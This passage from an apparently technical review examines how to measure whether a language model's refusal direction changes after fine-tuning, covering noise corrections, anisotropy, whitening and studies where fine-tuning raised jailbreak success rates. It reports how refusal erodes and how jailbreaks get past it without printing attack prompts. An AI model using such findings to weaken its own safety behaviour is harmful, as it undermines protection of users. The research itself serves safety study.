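The argument carries over to fine-tuning, which usually changes a model's behaviour more than mild quantization does. A researcher doesn't have to guess at c, though. For each prompt, they can take its deviation from the class mean in one checkpoint and the matching deviation in the other, and compute the dot product. Averaging these products within each class and adding the two averages gives the shared part of the summed variance, C. They can then remove the expected noise from all three parts of the cosine:

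corrected cosine = (r̃_A · r̃_B − C/n) / √((‖r̃_A‖² − S_A/n)(‖r̃_B‖² − S_B/n))

*When Does Training on Downscaled Images Yield the Same Gradients?* (Ji, 2026) applies a similar correction to training gradients by estimating the finite-sample bias of each comparison and subtracting it. The method fails if S/n is as large as the squared length of the estimated contrast, because the subtraction then leaves no positive length to divide by. Such a failure means that no contrast was found with these prompts.

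### Splitting the prompts in half

A second approach, which needs no variances, is to divide the prompts of each class at random into halves 1 and 2 and estimate a direction from each half in each checkpoint. This gives directions A1 and A2 for the aligned model and B1 and B2 for the fine-tuned one.

The cosine between A1 and B2 compares the aligned model with the fine-tuned checkpoint on separate prompts, so the errors are independent and the upward bias from shared prompts is gone. The cosine between A2 and B1 does the same, and averaging the two uses all the data. The cosine between A1 and A2 is the aligned model's *split-half reliability*, which falls short of 1 only because of noise. The cosine between B1 and B2 is the same measure for the fine-tuned checkpoint.

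The reliabilities also make it possible to undo the attenuation:

cos θ ≈ cosine between checkpoints / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the same relation for correlations between language models' patterns of unstable answers. Suppose the researcher in the earlier example has 256 prompts per class, or 128 in each half. The aligned model has a reliability of 0.86, and the fine-tuned checkpoint, whose contrast is half as long, has a reliability of 0.62. The cosine between checkpoints is 0.73. Dividing it by the square root of 0.86 × 0.62, which is also 0.73, gives a corrected cosine of 1, which indicates no change in direction.

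The result from any one split depends partly on chance. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026), which is about comparisons between models and recordings of brain activity, describes the usual practice of averaging over many random splits.

Halving the sample has a cost, because each direction rests on only half the prompts. If a researcher wants the reliability of the direction estimated from all of them, the Spearman–Brown formula converts the half-sample value h:

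full-sample reliability = 2h / (1 + h)

In the noise formula, halving the number of prompts doubles e, so the cosine similarity between directions estimated from the two halves is h = 1/(1 + 2e). The full-sample value is 1/(1 + e), which equals 2h/(1 + h). With a summed variance of 20 and 128 prompts per class, two halves of 64 give h = 0.76, which converts to a full-sample value of 0.86.

Split-half reliability can vary within one study even when every vector is computed from the same number of pairs. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, computed vectors for concepts such as happy and sad from 100 matched pairs of sentences or images, in three models that produce both text and pictures. Most vectors had a split-half cosine of at least 0.91, which converts to 0.95 or more for all 100 pairs. The image vectors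 for emotion and for left versus right in two of the models had split-half cosines of 0.45 to 0.84, which convert to about 0.62 to 0.91. The number of pairs that is enough for one direction may therefore be too small for another.

Some researchers already judge a cosine against how reliably the directions can be estimated, instead of against 1. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) compares two directions related to the stated costs of different diagnostic errors. It splits the patients into two groups, estimates each direction separately in each group, and uses the agreement between the two groups' estimates as the ceiling for the comparison.

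The noise ceiling has to be estimated from both checkpoints. Varshney compared the refusal direction of the full-precision Qwen model with those of two quantized versions, using the same 89 prompts per class. The cosine with the original was 0.9999 for the 8-bit version and 0.9647 for the 4-bit version. Directions estimated from random halves of the prompts had a cosine of 0.9825 in the original model and 0.9803 in the 4-bit version, so quantization had made the estimate only slightly noisier. The 4-bit version's score against the original was below its split-half value by more than twice the standard deviation across splits, and Varshney concludes that the direction had turned. The test is cautious because the comparison between models used the same prompts for both models, and all 89 per class. Both should have raised the score above the split-half value if the direction had not turned.

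For the 8-bit version, Varshney reports only that the test detected no movement. With so few prompts, the test could not have detected a score less than about 0.01 below the split-half value. To claim that two directions are the same, a researcher would have to decide in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the true difference is smaller.

### What the correction cannot fix

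Dividing by the reliabilities becomes unstable when either is small. Suppose the cosine between checkpoints is 0.25 and the aligned model's reliability is 0.86. If the fine-tuned checkpoint's reliability is 0.15, the corrected cosine is 0.70. At 0.10 it is 0.85, and at 0.05 it is 1.21, which is impossible for a cosine. Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, warns against treating corrected correlations above 1 as proof that two measurements capture the same thing, because sampling variability can explain them equally well. A corrected cosine needs its own margin of error that includes the uncertainty in the reliabilities.

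Random halves of one collection also share that collection's peculiarities. If all the harmful requests are short commands and all the harmless ones are polite questions, both halves will contain the same contrast in style, and the split-half cosine will be high even if much of the vector reflects style. This could explain why the directions of Joad and colleagues agree closely within a source but much less well between sources. Near-duplicate prompts also make the reliability estimate too high when one copy falls in each half, because the halves are then not independent.

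Nor does any division of the prompts measure chance differences between training runs, which only a repeated fine-tune can show.

### Bootstrap checks and intervals

The *bootstrap* estimates sampling error from a single set of prompts. The researcher draws a new set of the same size at random from the original, allowing repeats, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. They then recompute the direction from the new set and repeat the whole process many times.

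Nguyen and colleagues resampled their 256 prompts 64 times and found the cosines described earlier: above 0.9, except for 0.7 to 0.8 in early and middle layers of the post-trained Qwen3-8B models. They do not specify whether they compared each resample with the original direction or with other resamples, and this makes a large difference. Every resample comes from the same original set and inherits its error, so all of them agree with each other, and with the original, more than fresh prompts would. The formula for correlated errors gives the expected size of the effect:

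| Relative error e | Two fresh samples | Two resamples | A resample and the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Very large, with almost no true contrast | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The bottom row matters most because a resample would have a cosine of about 0.71 with the original direction even if the contrast were pure noise. Nguyen and colleagues found cosines of 0.7 to 0.8 in some Qwen3-8B layers. If they compared resamples with the original, directions from two fresh sets of prompts would have a cosine of 0.44 or less, and the direction in those layers may be almost entirely noise. If they compared resamples with each other, the cosine between fresh sets would be roughly 0.57 to 0.75. Either way, the paper's comparisons of training methods call for caution in those layers, especially as all the checkpoints saw the same prompts. The cosines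 above 0.9 elsewhere are more reassuring, since they imply at least 0.77 between fresh sets under the first comparison and 0.89 under the second.

A milder version of this overlap affects a result on how many examples a steering vector needs. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, such as personality traits, with 500 pairs of activations for each. Braun compared a reference vector computed from all 500 pairs with vectors computed from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs. For most behaviours, the average cosine passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. But the reference included the pairs in every subset, which raises the cosine. If the summed variance were 20 times the vector's squared length, this comparison would give 0.93 and 0.96, while two separate sets of 100 or 150 pairs would give only 0.83 and 0.88.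 The result is therefore compatible with noise as high as in the worked example, although the Qwen refusal directions were much less noisy.

Researchers also use the bootstrap to put an interval around the cosine between two checkpoints. If they ran the same prompts through both, each resample should use the same selection of prompts for both checkpoints to preserve the correlation between their errors. The usual interval, which covers the middle 95% of the resampled cosines, can still be in the wrong place, because each resample adds noise to the noise already in the original estimates. For example, if the contrasts are parallel, the true cosine is 1. With separate prompts, a summed variance of 20 and 128 prompts per class, the observed score is about 0.86 and the resampled scores average about 0.76. An interval around 0.76 may exclude both the observed score and the true value.

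One partial remedy is to estimate the bias as the gap between the observed score and the resampled average, then add that gap to the observed score. Here the gap is 0.10, so the corrected score is about 0.97, much closer to the true cosine of 1.

Confidence intervals based on a standard error are less reliable when the true cosine is close to 1. A cosine can't exceed 1, and near 1 it hardly responds to small changes in either vector, so the usual approximation breaks down. In simulations by Telezhkina and Wied with a true cosine of 0.99, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 99% of the time with 50 observations and 93% with 500. They suggest testing directly whether one vector is a positive multiple of the other. Their test requires a usable estimate of how the errors in all the entries vary together. This is easy to get for three coefficients, but 128 prompts per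 class are too few for 4,096 entries without further assumptions, so the test doesn't transfer directly to refusal directions.

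## How uneven activation geometry and shared prompt content distort the score

Running more prompts reduces sampling error, but it can't correct a cosine that mostly reflects something other than refusal. In many models, a few of the thousands of entries in a residual stream vector are far larger or more variable than the rest. The cosine sums the products of matching entries, so these few can largely determine it. Researchers call this unevenness *anisotropy* and the entries responsible for much of it *outlier dimensions*.

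### Why unrelated texts have similar activations

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured anisotropy as the average cosine between activations for randomly chosen words. If activations pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be 0. In GPT-2, an early language model with 12 layers, it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. A high cosine therefore doesn't necessarily mean that two activations are unusually similar. For example, if random words average 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than random words are on average.

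Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced much of this similarity to individual dimensions. They split the cosine between vectors u and v into one contribution per dimension:

contribution of dimension i = uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension out of 768 contributed about 99% of the average cosine similarity. In its final layer, the largest dimension had a mean value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08. Yet setting the dominant dimensions to zero barely changed the predictions of XLNet or GPT-2. The most variable dimensions in the models tested responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text.

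Recent models differ widely in how similar their activations are across inputs. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared activations on 20 neutral factual sentences in four small chat models. The average cosine was 0.686 in a Llama-3.2 model, 0.808 in SmolLM2, 0.845 in a Qwen2.5 model and 0.988 in Gemma-3 1B.

### A constant offset cancels

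A dimension can dominate the cosine between activations because its value is large on every prompt, or because its value varies a lot from prompt to prompt. Only the variation can affect a refusal direction. In this toy example, the first number is 100 for every prompt in both checkpoints:

| | Aligned model | Fine-tuned checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful mean | (100, 4, 0) | (100, 0, 4) |
| Harmless mean | (100, 0, 0) | (100, 0, 0) |
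| Contrast vector | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 0, 4) |

The two harmful means have a cosine of 0.998, but the contrast vectors are perpendicular. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that adding the same vector to every activation leaves the difference between two activations unchanged. Fine-tuning could move the shared offset from 100 to 150 without affecting the result, because each subtraction uses activations from a single checkpoint.

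Jeong's 0.988 is therefore a baseline for raw activations in Gemma-3 1B, not for refusal directions, and it shows how little a high cosine between raw activations can mean. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* used the same model and compared activations on the same text before and after training. At layer 13 of 26, the cosines at the end of training were 0.992 to 0.996 across four tasks, barely above Jeong's figure for unrelated sentences. The two studies used different texts, so the comparison is rough.

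### Raw activations and sparse features

That fine-tuning study also analyzed the activations with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that approximates each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Its encoder gives every entry, or *feature*, a strength and sets strengths below a threshold to zero. Its decoder then adds up the active entries, each multiplied by its strength. Training favors accurate reconstruction with few active features. Many of the resulting features respond to something a person can name, such as computer code or polite greetings.

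The study used autoencoders that Google had trained on the original Gemma model and left them unchanged. The largest turned each activation of 1,152 numbers into 262,144 feature strengths. The table gives the cosines between the original and fine-tuned models at layer 22, averaged over all tokens in the test texts.

| Fine-tuning task | Raw activations | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.557 |
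| School maths problems | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Safety training on harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The tool-calling run used only 50 training examples, while each of the others used 2,000. At layer 7 the feature cosines were higher, ranging from 0.874 to 0.949. The paper's introduction gives the lowest value as 0.509 instead of 0.557, without explaining the difference.

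The gap shows that a raw cosine of 0.96 can miss changes that a more sensitive measure detects, but not that 0.557 is the true similarity. The autoencoder subtracts a fixed vector before computing the features, which can remove some of the constant offset. Because of the threshold, a small change in an activation can switch a feature on or off. Similar dictionary entries can also exaggerate a change. If two entries have a cosine of 0.95 and fine-tuning moves an activation from one to the other, the raw cosine is 0.95 but the feature cosine is 0. Part of the drop may also come from a poorer fit, since the dictionary was built for the original model. Adding random changes to the original activations, equal in size to those from fine-tuning, would show how far the feature cosine falls without any training, but the paper doesn't report this test.

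Both columns provide little information about refusal, because the study didn't measure refusal rates or a refusal direction. If the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts differ by only 5% of an activation's length, that difference could reverse completely while the raw cosine stayed above 0.99.

### A shared difference does not cancel

The subtraction removes only what harmful and harmless prompts have in common. Any difference between the two collections besides harmfulness, such as length, punctuation, topic or style, also enters the contrast vector. If the harmless requests ended with a full stop and the harmful ones didn't, the contrast at the request's last token would include the model's response to a full stop. Some outlier dimensions in the older models responded to full stops. Length and style can also affect the activation at the template's last token, through its position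 and attention.

Suppose the first of three numbers responds to writing style and the other two are specific to refusal. The contrast vectors are

aligned model: (3, 1, 0)

fine-tuned checkpoint: (3, 0, 1)

The refusal-specific parts are perpendicular, so none of the old refusal signal remains. But the dot product is 3×3 = 9 and both vectors have length √10, so the cosine is 0.9. Style makes up 90% of each vector's squared length and accounts for the entire score. If fine-tuning had instead reversed the refusal-specific part, giving (3, −1, 0), the cosine would still be 0.8.

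More generally, if both contrasts share a component of length s and have other parts of length t at an angle φ to each other,

score = (s² + t² cos φ) / (s² + t²)

The next table keeps t at 1.

| Length of shared component | Score if the other parts are perpendicular | Score if they are opposite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

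Running the same prompts through both checkpoints doesn't remove the effect of a style difference between the harmful and harmless prompts, because both checkpoints receive that same difference. Split-half reliability can't detect the effect either.

A researcher can check for this problem by applying Timkey and van Schijndel's formula to the two contrast vectors. In the example, the first dimension contributes 0.9 and the others contribute nothing. If a few dimensions supply most of a real score, the next step is to test whether those dimensions also separate long harmless prompts from short ones, or one harmless collection from another. This check can miss a style difference spread over many dimensions.

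Joad and colleagues found weaker agreement between prompt sources than within them, which suggests that the source affects the refusal direction. It is hard to say how much of a typical direction comes from the source. Prompt collections can also cover different kinds of harm, so style may explain only part of the disagreement.

### A score can fall when refusal has not changed

The same large dimension can also lower the cosine when the refusal-specific part hasn't changed. Suppose the aligned model's contrast is again (3, 1, 0), and fine-tuning on long documents stops the first dimension from responding to the style difference. The new contrast is (0, 1, 0). The refusal-specific part is the same, but the cosine is 0.32, an angle of 72°. If the first dimension reversed its response instead, the cosine would be −0.8.

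Deleting every large dimension to solve this would be risky, because fine-tuning can make large directions important. *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space* (Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2021) studied BERT, an older language model, on a test of how similar two sentences are in meaning. Before fine-tuning, removing the 12 directions with the most variance raised the correlation with the correct ratings from 0.54 to 0.69. After fine-tuning on the task, it lowered the correlation from 0.84 to 0.82. Removing the 700 directions with the least variance, out of 768, lowered it slightly less. A researcher can test whether a large dimension matters for refusal by removing its class difference while the model runs and checking whether the refusal rate changes.

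### Other ways to measure the angle

Computing a difference of means doesn't require a definition of angle, as Yao and colleagues note, but computing a cosine does. The ordinary cosine gives every coordinate the same weight and treats the coordinates as perpendicular. Several alternatives change those assumptions, and they can give very different scores for the same two vectors. Here are the results for (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), with invented values for the spread of the activations:

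| Method | Assumption about the three numbers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cosine | None | 0.90 |
| Centring | Any mean | 0.90 |
| Standardising | Standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1 | 0.50 |
| Whitening | The same, with a correlation of 0.8 between the last two | −0.32 |
| Causal inner product | The first number hardly affects which token comes next | 0.08 |

*Centring* subtracts the average activation from every activation. It makes cosines between raw activations more informative, but it leaves a contrast vector unchanged because the average cancels when one activation is subtracted from another.

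*Standardising* also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, so a dimension no longer dominates merely because it varies a lot. Timkey and van Schijndel found that, of the corrections they tried, this brought cosine similarity closest to human judgements of word similarity. Centring alone failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three highly variable dimensions still determined most differences in cosine. But standardising treats each dimension separately, so it can't correct for dimensions that rise and fall together.

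*Whitening* corrects for this as well. It uses the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each dimension varies and how each pair varies together, and rescales the activations so that their variance is equal in every direction and no two dimensions are correlated. For contrast vectors r and r′,

whitened cosine = rᵀΣ⁻¹r′ / √((rᵀΣ⁻¹r)(r′ᵀΣ⁻¹r′))

The score in the table turns negative because the last two numbers normally rise together, so an increase in only one departs from that pattern in the opposite direction from an increase in only the other.

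In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) argue for whitening, based on tests of social bias in language models. In GPT-2, whitening reduced the average cosine between random words from 0.997 to almost 0. It also improved the results of models with extreme anisotropy on standard tests of semantic similarity. Over 30% of the 70 bias results gained or lost statistical significance. The measured effects moved in both directions, so whitening does not simply lower inflated scores.

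Whitening requires a good estimate of the covariance matrix Σ. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, used a whitened cosine to compare a safety direction with a reasoning direction in two Qwen2.5 models. The cosine was negative across the middle and later layers, with an average magnitude of about 0.13. These models have 2,048 and 3,584 dimensions, but a sample of 600 prompts, for example, can show variation in at most 599 directions, so the estimated Σ would have no inverse. A common remedy is to add a small constant, called a ridge term, to every variance. The ridge term alone sets the scale in directions that the sample misses, so the score can depend on how large a ridge term is chosen. Whitening also magnifies directions with little variance, where a small estimation error can have a large effect.

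A researcher comparing checkpoints should use the same Σ for both, or the score will also reflect changes in the spread of the activations. Estimating Σ from the scatter within each class is also better, because pooling the classes counts the gap between them as variance, which shrinks the contrast under study.

The *causal inner product* comes from Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. At the end of its computation, a language model takes the dot product of its final activation with a stored vector for each token, called an *unembedding vector*, to get that token's score. Park and colleagues wanted a geometry in which concepts that can vary independently, such as male or female and English or French, are perpendicular. For unembedding vectors a and b, their product is

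⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀΓ⁻¹b

where Γ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes the same calculation as whitening these vectors and then taking an ordinary dot product.

A refusal direction is a difference between activations, so it needs the matching formula for activations. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes changes of coordinates that transform activations and unembedding vectors in opposite ways without changing the model's output probabilities. Under such a change, the product for two activation directions becomes rᵀΓr′. The resulting causal cosine is the correlation, across the vocabulary, between the changes in token scores from adding r to the final activation and those from adding r′.

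This is a good reason to use it when the question is whether two directions favour the same next words. Its main limitation for refusal is that the interpretation applies at the end of the model, while researchers usually take refusal directions from earlier layers, whose effects pass through further computation. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the original method also relies on concepts that a pair of single tokens can express. Such a pair can rarely express the difference between a harmful request and a harmless one.

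It is also unclear what perpendicular concepts in this geometry reveal. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that similar results follow trivially from having so many dimensions. A version on LessWrong shows that random, untrained unembedding vectors produce the same pattern after whitening. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whitening by the unembedding covariance for carrying concept directions from one language to another. Across 17 models and four language pairs, it beat a method without whitening 50.3% of the time. Stretching by the same amounts in random directions won 51.0% of the time. This is evidence against the real directions having a special role in that task, though it is quite different from comparing checkpoints.

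The ordinary cosine is easy to reproduce because it needs no covariance estimate. It also matches the ablation experiment, which removes a component using the ordinary dot product. Multiplying the cosine by the length of the new contrast gives the class gap left along a frozen direction. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) finds that ordinary geometry partly captures meaning even though the training objective doesn't require it to.

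*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) shows when the choice of similarity measure is likely to matter. The study compared 19 measures on 19 models that turn sentences into vectors. Where variance was well spread, the best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with the correct answers by only 0.001 on average. Where a few dimensions held much of the variance, the improvement was 0.055, and most of it disappeared after Parupudi removed the dominant directions. The improvement had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of variance in the single largest dimension. The tests compared sentences, not contrast vectors, but a high share is an easily computed warning that the choice may matter in a refusal study.

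No experiment has shown that either the ordinary or the whitened geometry is correct for refusal directions. If both cosines fall after fine-tuning, the finding doesn't depend on which one the researcher chooses. If only one falls, the researcher needs to explain which dimensions cause the difference before calling the drop a change in refusal.

### Matching the prompts

None of these methods can separate the effect of harmfulness on activations from the effect of how the prompts were written. The most direct remedy is to use matched pairs of harmless and harmful prompts with nearly the same wording, length and format, such as a request for help picking the lock on one's own shed and the same request about a neighbour's shed.

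Pairing doesn't change the arithmetic. With n harmful prompts pᵢ and their harmless partners qᵢ, the average of the differences is still the difference of the averages:

(1/n) Σ (x(pᵢ) − x(qᵢ)) = μ − ν

Matching helps by balancing the groups. If it reduced the style component in the worked example from 3 to 0.5, the cosine between the two contrasts would fall from 0.9 to 0.2, much closer to the cosine of 0 between their refusal-specific parts.

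Matching prompts removes only the differences the researcher thought to match. Cao and colleagues used equal word counts, which control for length but not tone. Matching can also remove relevant differences. If both prompts in every pair contain the same alarming words, the contrast will omit the model's response to those words, even if that response contributes to refusal.

Zhu and colleagues gave each of 520 harmful requests both a standard refusal and an answer that began to comply, then compared the activations at the end of the two conversations. The request is identical within each pair, so its topic and style largely cancel. But the resulting vector separates refusing text from complying text, and it may reflect the length and wording of the answers. A cosine between this vector and a direction measured before the model answers would therefore compare different things.

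When matched prompts aren't available, a control contrast can help. The researcher collects harmless prompts in the style of each original collection, subtracts one mean from the other, and scales the result to a unit vector c. Removing the component along c from each refusal contrast gives

r − (r · c)c

In the worked example, c is (1, 0, 0). Removing the component along c leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the score drops from 0.9 to 0. In a real model, c may overlap with the refusal signal, so researchers should report the score with and without this correction.

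## What has been measured across fine-tuned checkpoints

Researchers have tracked chat models during ordinary fine-tuning, compared base models with the chat models trained from them, and surveyed publicly available fine-tuned models. Refusal directions rotated in all three settings, but refusal sometimes fell and sometimes rose.

| Study | Models compared | Refusal direction | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
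| Du, Fan and colleagues | Three chat models, before and during ten epochs of fine-tuning | Turned in every model, most in the first epoch | Successful attacks rose from 6–19% to 61–71% |
| Du, Li and colleagues | Base and chat versions of the same models | Very low cosine in Llama-3.1-8B | Refusals of harmful prompts were 21% in the base Llama and 98% in the chat version |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Three base models, each given three kinds of safety training | Moved away from the base model every time | Successful attacks fell from 33–72% to 0–34% |
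| Han and Takahashi | 20 public checkpoints and their aligned models | Cosines from 0.18 to 1.00 | Safety scores ranged from 18 points higher to 17 points lower |

Du, Fan and colleagues argue that the turning of the direction, which they call drift, is one of the causes of lost safety. Their argument has three premises:

1. Fine-tuning lowers the cosine between a model's refusal direction and the direction it started with.
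2. Refusal falls as the cosine falls.
3. Training that holds the direction in place also preserves refusal.

Something else could be causing both refusal and cosine similarity to fall. The case that drift in the direction reduces refusal therefore depends mostly on the experiments that tried to keep the direction from changing.

### Ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning

Du, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the chat versions of LLaMA2 7B, LLaMA3 8B and Qwen2 7B on 6,659 worked reasoning problems and 10,000 everyday examples from Alpaca. They used LoRA on the attention part of each layer. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them.

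The cosine fell throughout the ten epochs in all three models, most sharply in the first epoch. A diagram in the paper illustrates this with cosines of 0.75 after one epoch and 0.70 after ten, without naming a model or layer. Those values would put the direction 41° from the original after one epoch and only 4° farther from the original after ten. The paper's explanation for the sharp early drop is that the training loss is high at the start, so the first weight updates are large. In the two LLaMA models, the drift grew with depth. In Qwen2, it was greatest in the middle layers but also large in the late ones.

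The refusal tests used two sets of direct harmful requests and four sets of jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in wording designed to get past refusal. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. Averaged over the six sets, the attack success rate rose from 6% to 61% for LLaMA2, from 6% to 71% for LLaMA3 and from 19% to 69% for Qwen2. Jailbreaks account for much of the rise. On the direct requests, the rate for LLaMA2 rose less, from 0–2% to 31–36%.

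This is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can rotate the refusal direction. It is weaker evidence that refusal declines as the cosine does, because the paper reports cosines for every epoch but attack rates only before and after training. The paper relies on earlier work for the claim that safety degrades most at the start of training. Its own evidence for the link is that the cosine and the attack rate both changed over the same training run in three models.

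### What the penalty held in place

To test whether drift causes the loss, Du, Fan and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss. Let r̂ be the frozen refusal direction at some layer, x₀ the aligned model's activation at a token of a training answer, and x the activation at the same token during fine-tuning. The model then minimises

ordinary loss + α Σ |r̂ · x − r̂ · x₀|

where the sum covers all layers and answer tokens, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Each activation can move freely at right angles to r̂, but moving along r̂ is costly.

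A light penalty throughout training (α = 0.1 or 0.2) reduced successful attacks while keeping the gains in reasoning. A strong penalty (α = 1 or 2) reduced them further but limited the reasoning gains. Another version used a strong penalty for the first few epochs and none for the next ten, and a further version included 1,000 added safety examples. The table gives average attack success.

| Training | LLaMA2 7B | LLaMA3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
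|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 6% | 19% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61% | 71% | 69% |
| Light penalty throughout | 29% | 63% | 36% |
| Strong early penalty | 20% | 38% | 34% |
| Strong early penalty and safety examples | 13% | 9% | 18% |

Reasoning accuracy in the last three rows stayed within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty also brought the cosines closer to 1 in all three models, especially in the late layers. The version with an early penalty and safety examples had the least drift and the fewest successful attacks.

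The light penalty prevented 59% of the rise in attack success in LLaMA2 and 65% in Qwen2, but only 13% in LLaMA3. Penalizing only the last layer helped less than penalizing every layer. In LLaMA2, for example, attack success was 48% with the last layer alone and 29% with all layers.

These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers intervened and refusal changed. But the penalty doesn't act on the angle between the old and new directions. Suppose it worked perfectly, so that no activation on any harmful or harmless prompt moved along r̂. The two class means would then stay the same distance apart along r̂, and the new contrast vector would be

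r′ = ‖r‖ r̂ + w

where w is any vector perpendicular to r̂. The cosine between the old and new contrasts would be

cos θ = ‖r‖ / √(‖r‖² + ‖w‖²)

which can be well below 1 if w is long. The earlier toy model, with its original contrast of (3, 4, 0), shows how differently the penalty and the cosine respond:

| New contrast vector | Cosine with the old one | Class gap along the old direction | Possible with no penalty? |
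|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 5) | 0.71 | 5, as before | Yes |
| (0.3, 0.4, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | No |

The penalty allows a 45° rotation in the first case but discourages a change with no rotation in the second, because it acts to preserve the class gap along the frozen direction. This also limits rotation as long as the perpendicular component doesn't grow. Refusal may therefore have persisted because the gap was preserved, with the higher cosine as a by-product. To test this, an experiment would need to rotate the contrast while keeping the gap along the old direction fixed, or shrink the gap without rotating the contrast, and measure whether refusal weakens.

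The link to harmful requests is also indirect. The penalty applies to tokens in the training answers, and without the added safety examples nearly all of those answers are to harmless requests, so any effect on the harmful mean has to generalise from them. Du, Fan and colleagues give this as a reason for adding safety examples, but such examples also teach refusal directly. In LLaMA2, adding them without the penalty lowered attack success from 61% to 35%, so the last row of the table shows the combined effect of the examples and the penalty.

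Alternatively, the penalty may just restrain fine-tuning in general. The strong version did slow the learning of the task, as a general restraint would. The paper doesn't test this with an equally restrictive penalty along a direction unrelated to refusal. It does test a rival method, SWAT, which shifts more of the learning to parts of the model where training does little damage to safety. SWAT doesn't use a refusal direction, yet it held attack success in LLaMA3 to 31%, compared with 38% for the strong early penalty. In Qwen2 it did much worse, at 56%. The drift plots cover only ordinary fine-tuning and versions of the penalty, so they don't show whether SWAT also kept the refusal direction steady.

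The intervention therefore supports a narrower claim than Du, Fan and colleagues make. Limiting movement along the old refusal direction helped preserve refusal in three models, to different degrees, but it is still unknown whether the angle itself mattered.

### Training that adds refusal also turns the direction

A falling cosine doesn't show that a model has lost refusal. The cosine between two directions is the same whichever model came first, so it can also fall when a model learns to refuse.

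The low cosine that Du, Li and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B is an example, because chat training had added refusal. Their refusal experiments on Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models led to the same overall conclusion. For Llama they included a third model, Tulu 3 SFT, which was trained from the same base model on a different, openly published set of example answers. Tulu 3 SFT is not a stage in the official chat model's training, so the comparison doesn't show how the direction changed between those stages.

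Much else in these models stayed the same. The study examined the truthfulness direction and also mapped where the models store facts, by copying activations from a true statement into a false one and checking whether the model's true-or-false answer changed. The maps for the base and chat versions of Llama correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. A broad change in the model is therefore unlikely to explain the change in the refusal direction.

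Nguyen and colleagues made a more controlled comparison. They used three methods to train the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests. *Supervised fine-tuning* has the model imitate example answers. The *reasoning-augmented* version adds a written explanation of why a request is safe or harmful before each answer. *Preference training*, here with ORPO, teaches the model to favour one answer over another. In all three models, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other two methods.

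The reasoning-augmented direction was the most distinct. Supervised and preference training gave directions that were closer to each other than either was to it, in all three models. In Gemma, the cosine between the supervised and preference directions fell only from 0.8 to 0.72 through the late layers. The attack rates have a different pattern. This table gives the share of 420 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks, that drew a harmful answer:

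| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66% | 72% | 33% |
| Supervised | 34% | 31% | 7% |
| Reasoning-augmented | 7% | 8% | 4% |
| Preference | 1% | 0% | 4% |

Across these nine checkpoints, the similarity of two refusal directions was a poor guide to how similarly the models refused. Supervised and preference training produced the most similar directions, but their attack rates were the furthest apart of any two trained versions in every model. The reasoning-augmented models' attack rates were much closer to those of the preference-trained models. Refusals of harmless requests fit the directions better in Gemma, where the rates were 36% after supervised training, 32% after preference training and 1% after reasoning-augmented training. But in Llama and Qwen, the preference-trained model's rate was closer to the reasoning-augmented model's than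 to the supervised model's.

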